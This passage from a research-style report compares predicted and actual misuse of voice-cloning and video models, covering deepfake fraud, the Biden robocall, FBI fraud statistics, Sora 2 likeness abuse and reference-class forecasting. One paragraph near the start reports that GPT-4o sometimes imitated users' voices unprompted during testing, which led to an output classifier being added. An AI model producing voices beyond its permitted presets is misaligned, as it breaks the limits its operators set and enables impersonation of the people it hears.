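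| Conditions for wider release | None at launch | Consent check and no-go list | Consent procedure and detector |
| Position in 2026 | Open to the public | Cloning for eligible customers only | Research only, but Microsoft sells another cloning service |

### A voice that nobody asked for

GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024, can take in and produce speech directly. In June, OpenAI wrote that this created new risks, particularly in voice generation, and that it would restrict the model to preset voices. Its GPT-4o system card, published in August 2024, named fraud through impersonation and the spread of false information as possible harms. It also described rare cases during testing in which the model began imitating the user's voice without being asked to. OpenAI added a classifier that checks whether the output still matches an approved voice.

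No user had asked for the imitation, so it was not misuse, but it showed that the model could copy a voice it had just heard, even though the product offered only preset voices. A user who learned to trigger the imitation deliberately and get past the classifier could have used the model to clone voices. Anyone who forecast misuse only from the product's list of voices would have missed this possibility.

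### The Biden robocall

In January 2024, days before New Hampshire's Democratic primary, thousands of voters answered calls in which a voice like President Biden's told them to save their vote for November. Michigan Public's *How AI deepfakes polluted elections in 2024* reports that a Democratic political consultant commissioned the call and hired the street magician who made the audio for $1. The call reached an estimated 25,000 voters at most.

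The consultant said he had wanted to raise the alarm about AI. If so, he carried out the best-known example of this misuse because he feared it. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telecommunications, fined him $6 million. New Hampshire also brought criminal charges, but a jury acquitted him in June 2025.

Fortune (2024) reported, citing an unnamed source, that ElevenLabs suspended the account of the user who had made the audio. The 2023 safeguards had done little to prevent the call. Requiring payment is a weak obstacle when a clip costs $1, and tracing a clip helps only after someone has heard it. A block on the voices of leading politicians could have prevented this clip.

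The Verge deserves more credit for foresight than OpenAI. A year before the robocall, its reporters had used the same company's tool to fake the same politician, and had warned that such clips could spread misinformation. OpenAI's remark about an election year came two months after the robocall, though another case did follow in July 2024. Elon Musk shared a fake advert in which a clone of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire", without disclosing that its maker had posted it as a parody. Deepfakes of all kinds had little visible effect on that year's elections.

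### What the fraud figures count

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects reports of online crime from the public. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) is the first to count AI-related complaints separately. It counted 22,364 of them, with losses of $893 million, about 2% of all complaints and 4% of all losses. The table shows the types of crime most relevant to cloned voices. The percentages are calculated from the FBI's figures.

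| Type of crime, 2025 | AI-related complaints | AI-related losses | Share of all losses of this type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Tech and customer support fraud | 574 | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
| Confidence and romance fraud | 626 | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Employment fraud | 691 | $12.6 million | 3.5% |
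| Government impersonation | 260 | $7.1 million | 0.9% |

None of these rows is a count of cloned voices. In business email compromise, for example, a criminal poses as a company executive to obtain a payment, and may use a cloned voice or just have a chatbot write the email. Investment fraudsters use fake videos and voices of celebrities, but they also use AI to run thousands of text conversations at once.

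The closest available figure for losses from voice cloning covers "distress" scams, in which a caller pretends to be a relative in an emergency. The FBI puts these losses at just over $5 million for 2025. It describes voice cloning as the method but does not say that anyone confirmed a clone in each case, and a caller who cries over a bad phone line can pass for a grandchild without AI.

PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that the IC3 applied the AI label only when the person complaining mentioned AI. The count probably omits many real cases, because victims of a good clone do not realise that the voice is fake. People who have heard warnings about voice cloning may also blame it for a call from a good mimic, so the $893 million is not strictly a minimum, although the omissions are probably much larger than the false attributions.

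The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, provides even less evidence on this question. The FTC (2026) reported that people lost $3.5 billion to imposter scams in 2025, nearly three times as much as in 2020, but its announcement doesn't mention AI or cloned voices. Imposter losses rose by nearly 20% in a year, more slowly than losses to all kinds of fraud, which rose by about 25%.

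Much of this fraud does not need a cloned voice. The FTC (2026) attributes a 40% rise in reports of government impersonation partly to text messages about unpaid road tolls. According to PYMNTS's *Consumer Fraud Losses Quintupled Since 2020, FTC Says*, text messages were the most common way for fraudsters to make contact. A caller posing as a bank employee could use one of OpenAI's preset voices instead of a clone, because the victim has never heard the real employee speak. Cloning matters most when the victim knows the voice, as with a relative, a boss or a celebrity.

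### Why surveys give much larger numbers

In 2023 the security company McAfee surveyed about 7,000 adults in seven countries. One in ten said they had experienced an AI voice scam, and another 15% said it had happened to someone they knew. One in ten American adults would be more than 25 million people, over a thousand times the number of AI-related complaints of all kinds that the FBI received in 2025.

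The two numbers measure different things. McAfee's survey covered respondents' whole lives and included failed attempts, while the FBI counts complaints from a single year. Few people report a call they hung up on. Respondents also had to judge for themselves whether a voice was artificial. If 2% of American adults wrongly believed they had received such a call, a national estimate based on a survey would include about five million people who were never targeted.

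McAfee also sells protection against scams, so it benefits from reporting a large number. This doesn't make the answers false, but "one in ten" is not an estimate of successful fraud. Counting people who know a victim also makes the harm look larger, because several respondents may be thinking of the same person.

Other security companies have described possible misuse but have not counted cases. Recorded Future (2023) concluded that tools like ElevenLabs lowered the barrier for inexperienced English-speaking criminals and gave skilled ones new opportunities for high-impact fraud. This is plausible, but FBI and FTC figures cannot confirm it because neither agency publishes them by the offender's skill.

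Investigators could get a better estimate by taking a random sample of impersonation complaints, asking the victims for any saved audio, and testing it for signs of synthesis. Most scam calls leave no recording, and detectors make mistakes, but the estimate would at least be based on the voices themselves rather than on victims' guesses about whether they were cloned.

### Did holding the models back prevent harm?

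In *AI experts weigh the opportunities & risks of OpenAI’s Voice Engine* (Wright, 2024), Andrew Grotto, a security researcher at Stanford, said OpenAI was right to wait for more guardrails against abuse. Wright also wrote, incorrectly, that existing platforms such as ElevenLabs could not recreate a real person's voice. ElevenLabs had offered this for 14 months, and someone had already used its tool to fake the president's voice. OpenAI's caution therefore did not keep a new capability from criminals, because they could get it elsewhere.

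GZERO Media's *That robot sounds just like you* pointed out that one developer behaving responsibly does not mean the others will. By 2026 xAI offered voice cloning from a clip of up to two minutes. OpenAI therefore prevented only the additional harm its own release would have caused. The amount depends on how many would-be offenders gave up instead of using another tool.

Suppose 1,000 people would each have committed one fraud with Voice Engine if OpenAI had released it. If 95% of them succeeded with a rival's tool instead, withholding Voice Engine prevented 50 frauds. If 99% did, it prevented 10. Nobody knows the true percentage, and this four-point difference changes the estimate fivefold.

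Determined fraudsters probably did switch to another tool, since a small subscription fee won't deter someone who plans to steal thousands of dollars. The people most likely to give up are those who would misuse a tool they already have but wouldn't look for one, such as a teenager who wants to humiliate a classmate. Putting free voice cloning into ChatGPT would have given a vast number of people the ability at once. Grok users produced a flood of sexualised pictures even though "nudify" apps were already common, which is a good reason to take seriously the difference between having a tool and having to look for one.

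The existence of rivals is also a weaker excuse for a release than it appears. Each developer can truthfully say that its own release adds little to what is already available. But if they all release for this reason, the combined effect can be large, because prices fall, quality rises and a user banned by one company has many others to choose from.

Delaying a release can also give potential victims time to prepare. OpenAI asked banks to phase out voice checks, which take time to replace. But ElevenLabs had released its voice cloning tool in January 2023, so a bank that waited for Voice Engine before acting would already have been exposed for more than a year.

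Several kinds of evidence could narrow the range:

- **Tracing by tool.** ElevenLabs says it can trace its own clips, and OpenAI puts a watermark in Voice Engine's output. If investigators tested the audio from known frauds for such marks, they could see whether criminals use whatever is newest or stay with one supplier.
- **Changes in access.** ElevenLabs ended free cloning in February 2023. A count of abusive clips before and after, including those made with other tools, would have shown how many users stopped and how many moved.
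- **Refused requests.** OpenAI could publish how many applicants it turns away from Custom Voices and how many consent recordings fail to match. A near-total lack of suspicious requests would suggest that abusers had gone elsewhere or had never wanted the product.

A rise in the FBI's AI-related complaints for 2026 would not be enough to show that OpenAI's wider release in December 2025 increased the misuse of voice cloning. The AI-related label also covers text and video, and more victims may have learned to mention AI.

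Holding back Voice Engine and VALL-E probably prevented little organised fraud. It may have done more to prevent casual harassment, which the fraud figures do not cover.

### Verdicts on the forecasts

ElevenLabs did not mention the risk of abusive celebrity clips at launch, and such clips appeared within a week. This was the easiest misuse to foresee, because the company offered strangers a free tool that could copy the voice of anyone with recordings online.

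Those who warned in 2023 that politicians' voices would be faked were right. The robocall closely matched The Verge's test, but it was a small operation by someone who said he meant it as a warning, and it is not evidence of how widespread such misuse was.

Predictions of fraud by fake relatives were right about the kind of harm. Wright wrote in 2024 that it was hard to imagine how many elderly people might lose money to imitations of their grandchildren. The $5 million in recorded losses is about 0.02% of all losses reported to the FBI in 2025. Even if the true figure were 20 times as high, it would be less than 0.5% of that total. Such a loss can still ruin a family, but these scams have been a small part of online fraud so far.

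The forecast that clones would defeat banks' voice checks has been neither confirmed nor refuted. The FBI recorded about 4,700 account takeovers in 2025, with losses of $359.7 million, but it did not report how many involved a cloned voice. OpenAI's advice to banks was sensible even if such thefts were rare.

The prediction of fraud against companies is also only partly confirmed. Criminals use AI to pose as executives, but the $30 million in reported losses is not broken down into calls and emails.

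The forecasts probably missed fake job applicants. The FBI describes online interviews in which the applicant's lip movements don't match the voice, possibly because of a voice deepfake, and says that the usual aim is to get into a company's private network. Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft mentioned this use. A broad warning about impersonation could be read loosely to include it, but an employer would not have known from that warning to watch for fake applicants.

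Cloning celebrity voices for investment fraud may turn out to be the most costly use of the technology, because investment fraud accounts for 71% of the AI-related losses. OpenAI's proposed no-go list was meant to prevent copies of famous voices, though OpenAI had written about elections, not investments.

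## Video generators: predicted and actual misuse

A video generator can produce a face and a voice together, so it could add to the harms of both image generators and voice cloning. OpenAI published a system card for the first Sora in December 2024 and another for Sora 2 in September 2025, and reporters followed the second release closely. Google's Veo 3, released between the two, is a point of comparison. Some of the harms people associate with AI video predate all three models.

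### The Hong Kong video call

In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering company Arup received a message that seemed to come from the firm's chief financial officer in Britain, asking for a secret transaction. The employee suspected fraud at first, but then joined a video call with fake versions of the finance chief and several colleagues. The employee made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million, or about US$25.6 million.

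Hong Kong police made the case public in early February 2024, shortly before OpenAI previewed Sora and ten months before its public release. The police believed the fraudsters had downloaded real footage of Arup's staff in advance and used AI to add false voices. The fraudsters didn't need a model that could generate scenes from text. Even Sora 2 would have been poorly suited to this fraud, because it takes time to generate short clips and can't be used for a live conversation.

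If the same fraud had happened a year later, many people would probably have blamed Sora, although older face and voice tools were enough to commit it.

### The first Sora

OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) names "misuse of likeness" and "misleading or explicit video content" as possible new risks. It also mentions impersonation and social engineering (tricking people into handing over money or information). OpenAI treated non-consensual intimate imagery as an emerging risk of video generation, but did not estimate how much misuse would follow.

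The card's most specific prediction is that someone could present a generated scene of a protest as news, although the same scene could also be legitimate art. A filter that checks only the video, without its context, cannot distinguish the two uses. OpenAI concluded that preventing every misuse of this kind was neither practical nor advisable.

OpenAI was much stricter about real people. Only adults could use Sora, and only a subset of them could upload pictures or videos of people, in what it called a likeness pilot. Nobody in the pilot could upload images of children. Software rewrote users' requests to remove the names of public figures, and other filters looked for attempts to depict someone in a harmful or misleading way. OpenAI described uploads of real people as a "vector of potential misuse" that it wanted to study before opening the feature to everyone.

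The card also reports that the full system blocked 97.59% of about 200 prohibited requests for nudity or suggestive content, so about five got through. In a test of about 500 artificial prompts, a filter for deceptive election content caught 98.23% of the prohibited cases. But OpenAI released Sora five weeks after the 2024 US presidential election, so the filter went untested during the event that had worried forecasters most.

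Few cases of misuse were publicly recorded in the months after release. The restrictions may have worked, as DALL·E 2's seem to have. The model's videos also had no sound, which made it less attractive for deception than its successor. Some misuse may also have gone unrecognised, because OpenAI let paying users download videos without the visible watermark after artists complained that it got in their way. The files still contained metadata showing their origin, but a viewer on another site would not normally see it.

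OpenAI could see more of how Sora was misused than outsiders could. In a letter about intimate imagery, Chan Park, its head of policy for the US and Canada, wrote that the company had announced a public form for reporting violations when it launched Sora. The number of valid reports of each type would help to show whether predicted misuse was prevented or the prediction was a false alarm.

### A similar warning for a different product

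The Sora 2 card again names the use of people's likenesses without consent and misleading videos. What changed most was the product.

| | Sora, December 2024 | Sora 2, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | None | Synchronised speech and other sound |
| Maximum length at launch | 20 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Minimum age | 18 | 13 |
| Real people | Some users could upload pictures or videos of people | Users could record their own likeness and let others use it |
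| Sharing | Feeds of selected and recent videos | A social app with a feed, comments and messages |

Sora 2's likeness feature, called "cameo", let users record their face and voice, then choose whether to keep the result private, share it with friends or open it to everyone. Willison (2025), a software developer, guessed that OpenAI was building on the success of ChatGPT's image generator, which people loved to use for pictures of themselves and their families. Apart from this recording, users could not upload photographs of people or any video at launch.

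OpenAI staged the app's release, making it available by invitation only and at first only in the United States and Canada. Even so, people downloaded it a million times in under five days, according to *Sora 2 and the Deepfake Dilemma*, an article in a University of North Carolina law journal. This left OpenAI little time to learn from a small group of users before a large one arrived.

### Martin Luther King Jr. and the dead

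Videos of dead celebrities appeared almost at once. Michigan Public's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after 'disrespectful depictions'* (2025) describes fakes of Princess Diana, Kurt Cobain and Malcolm X, and clips that showed Martin Luther King Jr. stealing from a grocery store, fleeing the police and acting out racial stereotypes. Axios' *OpenAI's Sora deepfakes of Robin Williams, George Carlin spark outrage* (2025) reports that Williams's daughter Zelda asked people to stop sending her videos of her father, and that Carlin's daughter wrote that she received emails every day about AI videos of her father.

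On 16 October, after King's estate complained, OpenAI and the estate announced that the company had paused depictions of him while it strengthened its safeguards for historical figures.

The people who made these videos did not need to bypass a filter. Futurism reported that OpenAI had told PCMag it would "allow the generation of historical figures". The system card lists "not supporting text-to-video generation of public figures" among the safeguards at launch but does not mention this exception. *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), OpenAI's post about the app's protections, gives only one exception to the block on public figures, for those who use the likeness feature themselves. A lawyer for King's estate who read both could reasonably have concluded that Sora 2 would refuse to depict King.

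OpenAI justified the exception by citing "strong free speech interests" in letting users depict historical figures. This argument is serious, because novelists, satirists and film-makers portray the dead without asking their heirs, and heirs who could veto every portrayal could also suppress criticism. A ban on depicting any dead public figure would have stopped history teachers as well as people making racist jokes.

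King's daughter Bernice replied that many of the videos of her father were foolishness and "never rose to the level of free speech", Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. The First Amendment restrains the government, according to the North Carolina article, so it did not oblige OpenAI, a private company, to offer such videos. A realistic clip also differs from an actor's performance because a viewer who sees it on another site may mistake it for a recording.

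The law gave OpenAI only a weak incentive to settle in advance how Sora could depict dead public figures. In California, heirs own the rights to a public figure's likeness for 70 years after death, but the rules vary by state. The law professor Kristelia García said there could be "little legal downside" to waiting until someone complained, according to The Public's Radio's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after disrespectful depictions*.

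OpenAI's position changed within about a week. On 8 October Axios reported that representatives of "recently deceased" public figures could ask OpenAI to exclude them from cameos, and that the company had not explained what "recently" meant. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Halts Depictions of MLK After ‘Disrespectful’ Videos* (2025) quotes OpenAI's statement about King, who had been dead for 57 years, which said that public figures and their families should "ultimately have control" over the use of their likeness. But other historical figures remained available after OpenAI paused depictions of King, so in practice protection depended on having heirs who were organised enough to object.

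Not all of these videos are strictly misuse. Someone who made a silly clip of King for friends may not have meant to hurt anyone, and the dead cannot be defrauded or harassed. But their relatives can be, and sending a daughter fake videos of her dead father after she has asked for them to stop is close to harassment. The OECD incident monitor's entry *Families Condemn OpenAI Sora for AI-Generated Deepfake Videos of Deceased Celebrities* (2025) treats the families' distress as a realized psychological harm.

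The use of dead people's likenesses is better counted as a miss than a hit, even though the card names non-consensual use of likeness. The card's whole approach to likeness depends on consent from the person shown, which a dead person cannot give or refuse.

The published forecast missed this, but OpenAI's staff may still have expected it, because the company had made a rule for historical figures and so had evidently thought about them. The objections were also easy to foresee. George Carlin's estate had sued in January 2024 over an AI-made comedy special, and Zelda Williams had spoken out about AI in entertainment during the 2023 actors' strike.

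### Bryan Cranston and the actors' union

The fakes of Bryan Cranston, who was alive and had not agreed to them, are the clearest case of a harm that OpenAI named. He complained to SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union. On 20 October the union, OpenAI, Cranston and the main talent agencies published a joint statement (Geek Therapy, *SAG-AFTRA, OpenAI, Bryan Cranston Collaborate to Ensure Voice and Likeness Protections*, 2025). OpenAI expressed regret for "these unintentional generations" and said it had strengthened its safeguards. According to Michigan Public's *Hollywood pushes OpenAI for consent* (2025), OpenAI, the union and the agencies also backed the NO FAKES Act, a proposed federal law on digital replicas of performers.

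OpenAI required living people to opt in to being depicted in Sora 2 from the start, although some coverage made it sound as if the company had introduced consent only after the outcry. The rule that changed in October concerned copyrighted characters such as SpongeBob SquarePants, which users could at first depict unless the owner objected. Much of the public argument about Sora 2 was about copyright, which is mostly a different problem from deception or abuse.

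OpenAI was right about the kind of harm but too confident in the safeguard, though it is hard to say by how much. The card reports that the system blocked 98.40% of the test cases that combined sexual content with someone's likeness. It gives no figure for non-sexual videos of celebrities, which is what a Cranston fake would normally be, so readers could not tell from it whether one such attempt in ten would succeed or one in ten thousand.

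### Volunteers who got more than they had agreed to

Justine Ezarik, a YouTuber known as iJustine, opened her cameo to everyone in the first hours after launch and asked people not to abuse it. An account named "JustineLover" soon posted clips of sticky white liquid splattering over her, and later disappeared. Ezarik told the Washington Post, in a report The Philadelphia Inquirer ran as *Everything is fake on Silicon Valley’s hottest new social network* (2025), that she monitored how her cameo was used so she could delete anything that crossed a line.

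After the journalist Katie Notopoulos opened her cameo to other users, a stranger made a video in which she appeared pregnant. His profile contained only videos of women with large pregnant bellies, which she recognised as fetish content. *Urgent Demand for the Immediate Withdrawal of Sora 2 Video Generation Model* (2025), a letter from the American consumer group Public Citizen, lists other kinds of fetish videos that users made with real women's likenesses, including videos of inflated bodies and giantesses.

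OpenAI had identified part of this harm in the card, which mentions filters against "non-consensual nudity or racy output" in videos of real people. But a pregnant woman in ordinary clothes is neither nude nor racy, and a clip of her could be a harmless joke between friends. Willison (2025) called the problem seemingly intractable because there are so many fetishes that it is hard to imagine a filter recognising them all.

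The opt-in rule could not prevent this either. Notopoulos had agreed to let strangers use her face, though not for this purpose, and at launch users mainly controlled who could use their cameo, not what those people could do with it. OpenAI had presented this control as protection against misuse, but when people chose the most open setting, it gave strangers a ready-made likeness to use. The system card listed sexual misuse of likeness but not this form of it.

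OpenAI soon added finer controls, letting users keep their likeness out of political videos or ban certain words, according to an announcement by Bill Peebles, the head of Sora, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI brings more control to Sora*. These controls help most with misuse that the user can foresee, and a woman who has never heard of a pregnancy fetish is unlikely to ban the word "pregnant".

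OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) describes a later, stricter setting that limits major changes to a person's appearance and keeps others from putting that person in embarrassing situations. This setting was better suited to the problem because limiting changes to the body could block many fetish videos even when the fetish itself isn't recognised.

### Violence and deception

From mid-October, accounts on X and TikTok posted videos of women and girls being strangled, according to 404 Media's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Floods Social Media With Videos of Women Being Strangled*. One account posted dozens. OpenAI had correctly named violence as a risk, and its tests gave reason to expect that some violent videos would get through, because "violence and gore" had the lowest block rate of the six categories, at 95.10%. The tests did not show that people would run accounts devoted to one type of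 violence against women.

Ekō's *OpenAI's Sora 2 exposes teens to violent, racist and harmful content* reports that the campaign group's researchers used teenagers' accounts to generate videos of school shootings, drug abuse and self-harm. Adults ran these tests, so the results show what a teenager could have made, not how many teenagers made such videos. The researchers also found antisemitic and violent videos in those accounts' recommendations. This is more troubling because a teenager would not have had to ask for these videos, and OpenAI had designed the feed to be suitable for teens.

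Evidence on deception is more mixed. Realistic fake police body-camera footage was popular on the app from the first day. So were fake doorbell recordings, though many were absurd, such as one of a grandmother beating an alligator with a broom. The popularity of these videos does not show that they fooled viewers. OpenAI had conceded in the card that filters would miss some deceptive videos, and it relied on watermarks and metadata to help people identify them.

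Public Citizen reported that free online tools could remove Sora's visible watermark in under four minutes. Its conclusion that the controls were useless goes too far, because OpenAI also kept internal tools that could trace a video back to Sora without relying on the visible watermark. But those tools do little to help someone who sees the clip on Facebook decide whether to believe it.

### OpenAI's surprise

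A few days after launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *Sora update #1* that the company had discussed these issues at length beforehand but could now "do more than just theorize". He also wrote that people were making far more videos each than OpenAI had expected, many for tiny audiences. OpenAI had therefore underestimated how many requests its filters would face, and outsiders could hardly see any misuse in videos that went to only a few people.

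In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, Altman said that video affects people, and particularly rights owners, "very differently than still images, it turns out". He explained that a funny video of someone feels more real than a funny picture. OpenAI had partly anticipated this and set tighter rules for Sora than for images, but it had apparently misjudged how strongly people would react.

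In *OpenAI accused of ‘consistent and dangerous pattern’ rushing product to market* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2025), J.B. Branch, who wrote Public Citizen's letter, said that much of the harm seemed foreseeable and that OpenAI could have made many of the design choices before release. He is largely right about depictions of dead people and living celebrities. The exact fetish videos were harder to predict, but testers who asked how a hostile stranger might use an open cameo would probably have found the general problem.

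### Veo 3

Google's Veo 3 could generate video with sound in May 2025, four months before Sora 2. Google's general rules for generative AI products already prohibited hate speech and deceptive impersonation. Like Stable Diffusion's list of banned uses, these rules did not estimate the scale of misuse.

In June 2025 journalists at TIME tested Veo 3 by using it to make realistic clips of riots and election fraud. The following month the watchdog group Media Matters reported that racist videos were spreading on TikTok, many built on crude stereotypes of Black people. Some had millions of views. The videos carried Veo's watermark, so outsiders could tell which model had made them.

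The racist Veo clips didn't need a real person's face, so a rule about consent would not have stopped them. Sora 2 attracted more complaints about likeness, plausibly because the two products were designed differently. The Philadelphia Inquirer's article notes that Google's tools could create realistic people, but that OpenAI went further by encouraging users to make videos of specific people. The King videos combined both problems by applying racist stereotypes to a real man. The Veo clips had already shown, before Sora 2 came out, that some users would use a realistic video model for racist humour.

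### The end of Sora

On 24 March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, and the product became unavailable on 26 April. The company gave focus and computing power as its reasons. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that Sora used a great deal of computing power when all the leading AI companies were short of it. Sora's research team would continue to work on simulating the physical world for robotics. In a note to staff, Altman wrote that OpenAI was concentrating on AI agents and a new model, according to China Daily (2026). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) reported the end of a partnership under which Disney would have licensed characters for use in Sora and taken a $1 billion stake in OpenAI.

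Other accounts of Sora's closure focus on deepfakes. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator* quotes a critic named Gregory, who said that Sora had made people uncertain about everything from comedy to conflict footage from Iran, and that the consequences "will reverberate even if the app is gone". This claim about Sora's lasting effects is not evidence that deepfakes caused the closure.

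But OpenAI's own conduct suggests that it did not close Sora because of deepfakes. On 23 March, the day before it announced the closure, it published *Creating with Sora safely*, which let users make videos from photographs of friends and family if they declared that the people shown had consented. OpenAI would hardly have relaxed its rules on real people then if deepfakes were the reason for the closure. The criticism may still have made Sora less worth keeping, since moderation and negotiations with estates take staff time, but OpenAI did not give that as a reason.

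The closure also cut short the test of several forecasts. The permission to use friends' photographs ended when the app closed about a month later, too soon to learn much about whether users would falsely declare consent. Public Citizen had warned in November 2025 that Sora 2 threatened to erode trust in visual evidence before the 2026 midterms, but the app closed six months before the vote. Clips made earlier could still circulate, and other video generators remained, so the wider warning may have been sound. A forecast about a named product needs to state whether it still applies if the developer withdraws the product.

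### Verdicts on the video forecasts

| Forecast or rule | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| First Sora card: misuse of likeness, explicit and misleading videos | Little public record of misuse before Sora 2 | False alarm or successful prevention; the public record cannot settle which |
| First Sora card: social engineering | The Hong Kong fraud took place before Sora's release | The fraud does not count as a hit |
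| Sora 2 card: public figures blocked, with no mention of the dead | Demeaning videos of King, Williams, Carlin and others | Miss |
| Sora 2 card: use of living people's likeness without consent | Fakes of Bryan Cranston despite the opt-in rule | Named; safeguard weaker than the card implied |
| Sora 2 card: nudity and racy videos of real people | Fetish videos of volunteers, often without nudity | Named without anticipating the form |
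| Sora 2 card: violence | Accounts devoted to videos of women being strangled | Named without anticipating the form |
| Sora 2 card: deceptive videos that filters would miss | Realistic fake footage and tools that removed watermarks, but little measurement of how many viewers were fooled | Named; size unknown |
| OpenAI's expectation of how many videos each person would make | Far more than expected | Too low |
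| Google's rules: no hate speech | Racist clips with Veo's watermark and millions of views | Named as a banned use, with no estimate of size |
| Public Citizen: Sora 2 would erode trust in visual evidence before the midterms | OpenAI closed the app six months before the vote | Not testable for the months after the closure |

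## Predicting from earlier releases: reference-class forecasting

Most of the forecasts about image, voice and video models started from what the new model could do and how someone might abuse it. A forecaster can also start from earlier releases and ask how often a given harm followed them. The earlier releases form a reference class, and the share of them that led to the harm is the base rate.

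### The outside view

Reference-class forecasting goes back to the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977), who in *Intuitive Prediction* distinguished "singular" information, about the case at hand, from "distributional" information, about the outcomes of similar cases. When a publisher predicts the sales of a new novel, the plot and the author are singular information, and the sales of earlier novels are distributional. Kahneman and Tversky found that people rely mainly on singular information even when it is scanty and unreliable. Their remedy, now usually called the outside view, is to treat the problem as one of many and ask how such cases normally turn out.

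*From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells Kahneman's story of working on a team that was writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members guessed that they would finish in 18 to 30 months. Then someone asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar teams had taken. He said that about 40% had given up and none of the others had finished in under seven years. He also thought his own team was slightly below average. They carried on and took eight years.

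Kahneman and Tversky did not want forecasters to throw away their own impressions. They proposed moving the intuitive guess towards the average of the class:

estimate = class average + ρ × (intuitive guess − class average)

Here ρ is the correlation between past guesses and outcomes. If books of a certain type sell 4,000 copies on average and an editor expects a new one to sell 12,000, a ρ of 0.6 gives an estimate of 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800. If the editor's guesses have no relation to sales, ρ is 0 and the estimate is 4,000 for every book. Nobody has scored enough misuse forecasts to calculate ρ for the people who make them, but the record for images, voices and video gives little reason to think it is close to 1.

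Flyvbjerg turned the idea into a procedure for large building projects. The forecaster chooses a class of similar past projects, finds the spread of their outcomes, and places the new project in that spread. In 2004 consultants applied the procedure to a planned tram line in Edinburgh, whose promoters had budgeted about £320 million, including £64 million to cover risks and optimistic estimates. Using the cost overruns of earlier rail projects, the consultants calculated that £357 million would give an even chance of staying within budget and £400 million an 80% chance.

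Flyvbjerg lets managers assume a smaller overrun only if they have evidence that they estimate costs significantly better than the people behind the earlier projects did. For a media model, a documented filter on the training data could justify forecasting less misuse than earlier releases had. A developer's statement that it takes safety seriously would not, since nearly every developer makes one.

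He also distinguishes honest optimism from deliberate understatement by people who want a project approved. The outside view can correct both, but people who benefit from a low estimate don't want to use it. A company about to launch a product has much the same incentive as a railway promoter, so an outsider may have to make the estimate.

The method is difficult to apply to a new modality. Flyvbjerg concedes that a good class is harder to find for unfamiliar technologies, and that the outside view may fail to predict an outcome beyond all precedent. *Reference class forecasting*, by Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, notes that questions remain about the method's validity and limits even for construction. Flyvbjerg also had data on 172 roads, 46 rail projects and 34 bridges and tunnels, whereas no comparable list of media models exists.

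### Ten releases

Suppose a developer is about to release a new video model, and a forecaster wants the probability that people will widely use it to make sexual material. This outcome includes material that harms nobody, because the record of non-consensual imagery alone is too sparse to compare models. The table lists ten earlier releases. "No" means there is no good public record of widespread sexual use. The entries for Stable Diffusion 2 and SDXL (successors to the original Stable Diffusion) and Wan 2.x (a video model from the Chinese company Alibaba) come from Kamachee and colleagues.

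| Release | Modality | Access | Widespread sexual use |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 2, 2022 | Image | Hosted | No |
| Stable Diffusion 1, 2022 | Image | Open weights | Yes |
| Stable Diffusion 2, 2022 | Image | Open weights | No |
| ElevenLabs, 2023 | Voice | Hosted | No |
| SDXL, 2023 | Image | Open weights | Yes |
| Sora, 2024 | Video | Hosted | No |
| Wan 2.x, 2025 | Video | Open weights | Yes |
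| Veo 3, 2025 | Video | Hosted | No |
| Grok's image and video tools, 2025 | Image and video | Hosted | Yes |
| Sora 2, 2025 | Video | Hosted | No, though users made fetish videos |

The raw share is four in ten. With so few cases, raw shares can be absurd: a class of one case gives either 0% or 100%. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule that avoids this. If the outcome occurred in s of n cases, the probability that it will occur in the next one is

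(s + 1) / (n + 2)

The rule assumes that every underlying rate between 0% and 100% was equally likely before the forecaster saw any cases, and that the cases are alike and independent. With no cases, it gives 50%. For the ten releases, it gives 5/12, or 42%.

The answer changes with the class. The last column shows the range that contains the underlying rate with 90% probability on the same assumptions.

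| Reference class | Cases | Yes | Laplace's rule | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All image, voice and video models in the table | 10 | 4 | 42% | 20–65% |
| Hosted models | 6 | 1 | 25% | 5–52% |
| Open-weight models | 4 | 3 | 67% | 34–92% |
| Open-weight models apparently trained on sexual content | 3 | 3 | 80% | 47–99% |

The outcome would seem slightly unlikely to a forecaster who chose the broadest class and very likely to one who chose the narrowest. Kahneman and Tversky noted that a broad class gives a better estimate of the spread but may be too mixed for a meaningful comparison, while a narrow class may contain too few cases to show the full range of outcomes. For example, ElevenLabs's voice tool could not make pictures, so counting it as a "No" for sexual imagery in a broad class gives no information about a video model.

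The narrow class has a worse problem. Researchers have documented sexual training material for only one of its three members, Stable Diffusion 1. Stability AI's technical report on SDXL gives no details about such material, and Alibaba reported that it had filtered Wan's training data. The main reason to believe that those two models learned from sexual images is that people use them to make sexual images. A forecaster who includes them for that reason is using the outcome to choose the cases, which guarantees a high base rate. Without them, the class has one member and the estimate falls to 67%, with a range of 22–97%. If that one case had had the opposite outcome, the estimate would have been 33%.

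Even three independent cases would prove little. If the true rate were 50%, three out of three would happen one time in eight. A forecaster would need 28 cases without an exception to be 95% sure that the rate is above 90%. These three are also not independent, since Stable Diffusion 1 and SDXL came from the same company and many of the same people modified both.

Grok is a good test of the last step, adjusting for documented differences. When xAI launched its image and video tool in August 2025, four hosted models in the table were already out, and none had a record of widespread sexual use. Laplace's rule alone would have given 1/6, or 17%, which was far too low. xAI had built in a "spicy" setting for sexual material, while OpenAI had filtered it out of DALL·E 2 and Sora. Anyone could verify that difference before the abuse began, and it justified a much higher figure.

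### Are video models repeating the history of image models?

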